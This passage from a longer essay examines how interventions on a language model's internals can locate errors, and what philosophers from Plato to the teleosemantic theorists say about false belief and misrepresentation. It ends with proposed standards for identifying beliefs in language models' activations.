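Researchers often reply that interventions on the model's internals can decide between rival explanations. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, defines what such an experiment measures. For an intervention I at stage j of the model, the drop in error is

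Δ_j = E[err(Y, x)] − E[err(Y^I, x)]

where err is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, Y is the model's usual answer to input x, Y^I is its answer after the intervention, and E is the average over inputs. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons reduced errors on decimal comparisons from 45% to 24%, so Δ was 0.21, though rival accounts of that error remain.

Boman points out that a positive Δ does not identify a single root cause, because the stages interact and a change at one stage affects everything after it. In the faulty Network 1, for example, the AND unit is stuck at 0, so the network is wrong on one input in four. On that input, setting the AND unit to 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, and setting the OR unit to 0 instead gives 0 − 0 = 0. Both outputs are correct, and both interventions have a Δ of 0.25, even though only the AND unit is faulty.

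An intervention can also work for reasons unrelated to the content of the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) started with 12 neurons that strongly affected how Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. The same doubt applies to the Bible-verse neurons.

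Yavuz then tested questions that require two steps, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero could make a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three models. Copying all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. An investigator who had found only one of those subsets could easily have mistaken it for the whole cause.

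Interventions also depend on what the investigator has already found. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose their targets with tools such as regression, clustering or principal component analysis. If those tools miss the hard feature, nobody will intervene on it. A successful intervention then confirms that the easy feature matters but doesn't show that the tools missed another.

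### Causes that hide each other

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) describes a related problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Someone who removes one rock at a time will see the bottle break each time and conclude that neither rock broke it.

The film review that contained both "superb" and "a triumph" was an example of this. A strong intervention can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its score for a copyright tag and 1 for a hurdle, and answers "horse" if the total is at least 1. If the investigator sets the tag's contribution to −10 for every picture, the classifier no longer labels any of them "horse", even those with a hurdle, so the tag looks like the only cue. Lampinen and colleagues warn that strong interventions can overwhelm other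 causes in this way. This is a practical concern because several of the experiments on familiar names needed unnaturally large changes.

Mueller recommends intervening on combinations of components, using varied inputs, and activating normally inactive components as well as switching off active ones. In the example, adding either a tag or a hurdle to a picture with neither would raise the total from 0 to 1 and reveal that the added cue matters. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Yavuz's separate subsets are suggestive, but showing that different neurons can each change an answer doesn't establish that each was sufficient to produce it.

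### What an experiment can establish

He and colleagues worked out which claims about a network's mechanism a finite experiment can establish. Let D\* be the average amount of evidence that each trial of the best available experiment provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If D\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. If it is positive, an experiment that is certain to confirm the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

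ln(1/α) / D\*

trials, where α is the accepted risk of confirming a false claim. With α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.03, that is about 100 trials.

They applied this to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. A typical claim was that some set of at most k attention heads carries the information a task needs. To test it, they replaced the heads' activations with those from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed to match. Such a claim can be true of several sets, so certifying it does not show that a set is the only one.

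Investigators can establish that a specific change removes some share of the errors on one kind of input, and they can reject a rival explanation that predicts a different result. These results show what a component does, but not whether its content depends on facts outside the model. Showing that a cause is the only one is much harder, because it requires testing combinations. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons in 4,096 runs, but 40 neurons would require more than a trillion.

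## Philosophers on how false beliefs arise

Experiments can show what a component of a network does, but calling the result a mistake takes a further judgement. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what a mistake is. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921), Socrates asks how anyone could judge that 5 and 7 make 11. To mistake 12 for 11, a person must think about both numbers. That seems to require knowing both, and someone who knows both should be able to tell them apart.

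### The wax block and the aviary

Socrates first compares memory to a block of wax that holds imprints of what a person has perceived. A man who knows both Theodorus and Theaetetus has an imprint of each. If he sees them indistinctly from a distance, he may fit the sight of one to the imprint of the other, as people sometimes put a shoe on the wrong foot. Some people do this often, because their wax is too soft, too hard or mixed with dirt, or because the imprints are crowded into too little space. The account therefore covers recurring errors as well as occasional ones. An investigator who followed it would check the stored imprint and the new perception separately, then check how the two were matched.

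Mental arithmetic is a counterexample to the wax block model. Someone who adds 5 and 7 in his head isn't looking at anything, so he can't have matched a perception with the wrong imprint. To answer 11, he would have to confuse the imprint of 12 with the imprint of 11, which is impossible on that model. Yet people do get such sums wrong, and more often with larger numbers, as Theaetetus points out.

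Socrates then distinguishes possessing knowledge from having it to hand, as a man can own a cloak without wearing it. He compares the mind to an aviary that is empty in childhood and gradually fills with birds, which are pieces of knowledge. Using a piece of knowledge means catching its bird again. Someone adding 5 and 7 may reach for 12 and catch 11, as one might catch a ringdove instead of a pigeon, even though the right bird is also in the aviary. The language models that had to copy "apple" and wrote "banana" seem to fit this description, since a probe could often still recover "apple" from their activations.

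Socrates objects that the aviary makes knowledge a cause of ignorance. The man is holding the knowledge of 11, so he ought to recognise it as 11. If holding it can deceive him, then ignorance might as well make people know things and blindness make them see. Theaetetus suggests that some of the birds are pieces of ignorance. But a man who catches one of these thinks he has caught knowledge, so he has again mistaken one thing for another, and how he could do so is still unexplained. The same problem would arise with a second aviary stocked with knowledge about which birds are which.

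The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* says that Plato's aviary model of false belief fails because its birds are too simple. A person can think of the same number as "the sum of 5 and 7" and as "the integer 12" without connecting the two. A bird that is just the knowledge of 12 has no such aspects. On this reading, Plato was showing that Theaetetus had too simple a view of what thoughts are made of, and was not himself puzzled by false belief.

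The objection to the aviary also applies to diagnosing a model. Saying that the model retrieved the wrong value only restates the error unless we also explain why it retrieved that value. In a network, this explanation can end the regress, because the part that selects a value doesn't have to know anything. For example, if repeated mentions of "banana" make an attention head's fixed calculation favour that word, this explains the wrong choice without a second aviary.

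### Descartes on assent

In the Fourth Meditation (1641), Descartes argues that neither the will nor the understanding is by itself the source of error. The understanding presents ideas, and there are many things it does not grasp clearly. The will affirms or denies, and nothing stops a person from affirming something that the understanding has not made clear. Error comes from this mismatch. *On Descartes' Notion of the Extensiveness of Intellect and Will* quotes the rule he drew from it, which is to judge only what the intellect clearly and distinctly reveals. Because people cannot concentrate on one thought all the time, Descartes recommends attentive, repeated meditation until following the rule becomes a habit. (He means attention in the everyday sense, which has nothing to do with attention weights.)

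A diagnosis along these lines would compare how strongly a system commits to an answer with how much information it has to support it. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, it was ignorant but not in error, while its answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers went beyond the information it had. Descartes's advice to consider a matter again before judging resembles Tsui's addition of "Wait" after a model's mistake.

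The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag is harder for Descartes to explain. Training had made the tag count as evidence for "horse", so by the classifier's own weighting, its answer did not go beyond its evidence. Descartes could reply that the evidence was never clear and distinct, but an investigator would then need a way to measure clarity without already knowing that a tag is a bad reason to answer "horse".

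### Spinoza on what is missing

In Part II, proposition 35 of the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza defines falsity as the lack of knowledge that inadequate, or "mutilated and confused", ideas involve. He holds that nothing present in an idea makes it false. He also distinguishes falsity from complete ignorance, because being ignorant is different from being mistaken.

Someone who looks at the sun may imagine that it is about 200 feet away. Spinoza attributes this error to the person's ignorance of the true distance and of why the sun looks so close, not to the image itself. An astronomer who knows both still sees the sun the same way but is not deceived.

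An investigator following Spinoza would ask what could have prevented the tag from determining the horse classifier's answer. In the same study's neural network, earlier training on horses may have prevented this. A heatmap can't show what the classifier lacks, since it only highlights what contributed to the answer. The investigator has to compare the classifier with a system that classifies the picture correctly, or supply the missing information and run the classifier again. The second test is important because any system lacks countless ideas, most of which wouldn't change the answer.

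Spinoza's example also suggests that a repair can work without removing the old representation. The astronomer still sees the sun as nearby despite knowing its true distance. Similarly, a probe might still find the tag in the retrained classifier's activations as easily as before, even though the tag no longer affects the answer.

### What the frog's signal represents

These accounts take for granted what a mistaken thought is about. Socrates can stipulate that a bird is the knowledge of 11, but nobody can stipulate what a signal in an animal or a network represents. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond, many of these are flies, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet thrown past it. It behaves the same way whether the signal that triggers the snap misrepresents the pellet as a fly or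 correctly represents a small, dark, moving thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* starts with a crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that cats usually cause Joan to believe that there is a cat, but today a small fox does. Since foxes can also cause the belief, its content must be "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. Any apparent error adds another item to what the state represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or". On the crude theory, the classifier's "horse" state would mean "horse or tag", and it would be correct about a tagged sports car.

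Many philosophers regard the ability to misrepresent as essential to representation, which is why Harding made it a condition. Several theories allow for misrepresentation by appealing to biological function. A thing's function, in this sense, is roughly what natural selection favoured it for doing. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a signal could have the function of corresponding to flies and fail to do so when a pellet sets it off.

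Fodor replied that functions can be ambiguous too. If every fly in a pond is a small, dark, moving thing, and every small, dark, moving thing there is a fly, then frogs that snap at one also snap at the other and eat equally well. Their evolutionary history therefore gives no reason to say that the signal's function is to detect flies rather than small, dark, moving things.

Fred Dretske had discussed a similar ambiguity in certain ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them draw them down towards magnetic north, into sediment without oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. They seem to be wrong about where the oxygen is, but they have made no mistake if their magnets' function is only to indicate the local magnetic field. In 1986, Dretske proposed that a creature's states have a definite content only if it can learn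 new ways of detecting the same thing. The content is then the thing itself, because no fixed list of signs, such as magnetic fields and light levels, could cover every way the creature might learn to detect it. By this standard, a frog whose only way of detecting flies is inborn would have no definite content to get wrong. Critics objected that this rules out inborn perception, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the general requirement.

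Ruth Millikan bases the signal's meaning on how the animal uses it. The function of the frog's prey-catching system is to feed the frog. In the past, it did so when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means "frog food here" and is wrong when a pellet triggers it. Critics reply that catching an infected fly, or a fly with a crow nearby, would not have helped the frog either, so the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of signalling them.

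Karen Neander holds that a frog's visual signal is about whatever its visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, so the signal is correct about the pellet. The frog can still make errors on this account. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

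Nicholas Shea's theory starts with an outcome that a system brings about in response to a range of inputs, and that has been stabilised by natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival. Internal states get their content from the relations to the world that the system exploits to bring about that outcome. If the frog's outcome is getting fed, the theory would seem to favour food or flies over small, dark, moving things as the content of the frog's internal state, and it may share the problem of overly specific contents with Millikan's theory.

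The table includes two compromises described in the same encyclopedia entry, from Nicholas Agar and Manolo Martínez.

| Account | What the frog's signal represents | Is snapping at a pellet a misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Anything that causes it, including pellets | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
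| Martínez | A fly | Yes |

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the proposed solutions is convincing. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes three philosophers who considered the whole project a failure, but credits it with important progress. Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, accept that the frog's signal has no single correct interpretation.

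A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski suggests that both kinds of content are useful for diagnosis. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes red things cause a pleasant brain state. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see something red, and so avoid the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place free of predators. Pietroski notes that if someone plants a red flag among the predators, the kimu will walk towards it. Predicting this mistake requires knowing that the state responds to red, which is what it represents on Neander's theory, while explaining why it is a mistake requires knowing how the response helped the kimu survive.

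### Why activations might not be enough

If content depends on what a signal is for, there is a general argument against diagnosing errors from activations alone:

1. An error is a false representation.
2. Whether a representation is false depends on its content.
3. Its content depends on its function, history or environment.
4. A record of activations does not include the system's function, history or environment.
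5. So activations alone cannot show that a state is in error.

The horse classifier only partly supports the first premise. When the classifier detected a horse in the picture of the tagged sports car, it plausibly represented something false. But it also relied on the tag in pictures that did contain horses, where its answer was true. The premise covers the wrong answers but not this reliance on the tag, which an engineer would also want to know about because it causes those wrong answers.

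The second premise is hard to dispute. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the belief that today is sunny, which might be false when the belief that today is hot is true. The truth of each belief depends on both its content and the weather. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and mistakes it for a cat applies a representation with the content "cat" to the paper. To find the error, one has to know both that content and what is in the street.

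In many cases, this dependence on outside facts is enough to establish the conclusion without the third premise. Even if the classifier's activations came labelled "horse", an investigator would still have to look at the picture to find out whether it showed a horse. The judgement that 5 and 7 make 11 is different because it is false whatever the world is like. An investigator would still have to establish that a network's activations were about 5, 7 and 11, but once they knew that the network had made this judgement, they would need no further facts about the world to know it was false.

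The third premise is more controversial. Hilary Putnam supported it by imagining a planet where the liquid in the oceans looks like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person there could be internally just like someone on Earth and yet mean something else by "water". Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by an accidental collision of particles. Because Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, the usual functional theories imply that his states have no content that can be true or false, even though Davidson's friends would notice no difference. Many people find this absurd. Some defenders of the theories reply that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, just as people could once imagine water without H₂O, although water is H₂O.

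The horse classifier provides a less fanciful example. Suppose the owner of the archive that tagged the pictures used the same program to find copies of its photographs. Given a tagged picture of a sports car, the program would have the same activations and give the same output as before, but it would now be right if the picture came from the archive. It would be wrong about every untagged horse it picked out. This example is more realistic because people often use copies of one program for different purposes, while exact physical copies of people exist only in thought experiments.

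Even with the original purpose, the theories may disagree about the classifier. On an account like Millikan's, the state would mean "horse" because the people who use the labels want pictures of horses, so the answer about the car would be an error. An account like Neander's, extended from natural selection to training, could give a different result, because training shaped the program to respond to the tag as well as to patterns typical of horses, and it did so with the tagged car. If the tag appeared only on horse pictures during training, Fodor's ambiguity arises too, because responding to the tag was then a way of responding to horses. Both accounts rely on facts about users or training that are missing from the activations.

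The fourth premise is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the argument draws. Activations can be evidence of a function without including it. A biologist who finds an eye in an unfamiliar animal can reasonably infer that it is for seeing. Similarly, readings of Claude Opus 4.6's activations helped Anthropic's researchers guess that its training data was faulty. The argument shows only that activations don't logically guarantee that a state is in error. They could still make an error probable to someone who knows how such systems usually develop.

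### Prediction and repair without a theory of content

An engineer can often do without content that depends on the environment. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests three ways to handle that dependence. Investigators can include facts about the environment in their evidence. They can limit themselves to narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. Or they can replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", usually with little loss of explanatory power.

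To repair the horse classifier, the engineer needs to know that a certain pattern of pixels raises the "horse" score. This is enough to predict how the classifier will label the sports car, and it suggests covering the tags and retraining. The engineer doesn't have to decide whether the state means "horse" or "horse or tag". Two networks that behave identically can need different repairs, whatever their states mean. If random numbers happened to produce an exact copy of the classifier, the engineer would repair this Swampman classifier in the same way.

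The program's purpose matters again when the engineer decides what to repair. The archive's owner would want to keep the response to the tag and remove the response to horses. The engineer and the owner have the same internal evidence, so it supports only the conditional diagnosis that relying on the tag is a fault if the program is supposed to find horses.

Another reply is that the first premise is too narrow, because some errors involve no false representation. On Neander's account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly, even though the snap is wasted. A model may likewise represent a seahorse emoji adequately and write the wrong symbol only because no token matches. It may also encode the correct word and then fail to use it. In these cases, internal evidence can provide much of the diagnosis, because the fault lies in what the system does with a representation, but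 someone still has to know which output would have been right.

### Looking for false beliefs in a language model

Finding a false statement in a language model's activations does not show that the model believes it. Chalmers distinguishes a proposition, such as "there has been an earthquake", from the attitude a system has towards it. The system might treat the proposition as true, as a goal or as a supposition to reason from. If there has been no earthquake, only treating it as true is a false belief. A list of active concepts may not identify the proposition either, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal for interpretability researchers, which means recording a system's most important attitudes and the propositions they concern.

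Chalmers also suggests a test that doesn't require access to the activations. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer probably has a false belief, while a model whose answer depends on the wording probably makes different judgements at different times. By this test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't have a stable belief that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, because it answers correctly with some prompt layouts. But stability can be misleading, as in the letter-counting study, where Qwen answered 1 for nearly every word. This looks more like a default answer than a separate false belief about each word.

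Researchers can study a false belief by creating one. They have altered GPT-J, a large language model, so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone who believed it was there would. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Although the alteration affected more than one sentence, its effects were narrower than those of a person's belief.

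*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling a model's internal representation of sentences as true or false belief-like. A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the representation should mark most sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. Once investigators can identify true beliefs reliably, they can look for systematically false ones. Interpreters of an unknown language similarly begin with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before they attribute mistakes to a speaker. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model's trainers could deceive it about everything, like the demon Descartes imagined. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains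 why a model succeeds.

A probe can be accurate without detecting what a model believes, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had seemed to detect a model's beliefs. The original sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding negations lowered the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when their training had included some other negated sentences.

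The second requirement is coherence. If the representation marks a sentence as true, it should mark the sentence's negation as false, and rewording the sentence shouldn't change how it is marked. Investigators can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent representation can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

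The third requirement, uniformity, is that the same decoding method should work across subjects. Without it, a probe that worked on statements about cities might fail on statements about medicine. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity when they showed that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could change when the statements were negative.

The last requirement is that the model must use the representation, which investigators test by changing the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If investigators alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, the model should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. Herrmann and Levinstein omit Harding's condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. They consider it redundant because anything that marks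 sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

These requirements let investigators argue that a state is a belief without first settling what the frog's signal means. But investigators have to check accuracy against uncontroversial facts from outside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such facts, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" coincide. They differ on popular misconceptions, where many systematic errors are likely to be. If a probe marks "there is a seahorse emoji" as true, the model may have a false belief about emojis or an accurate representation of what many people remember. Investigators could try to distinguish these by reversing the representation and asking the model whether the emoji exists and whether many people think it does. If only the answer about what people think changed, the representation would probably concern people's opinions.
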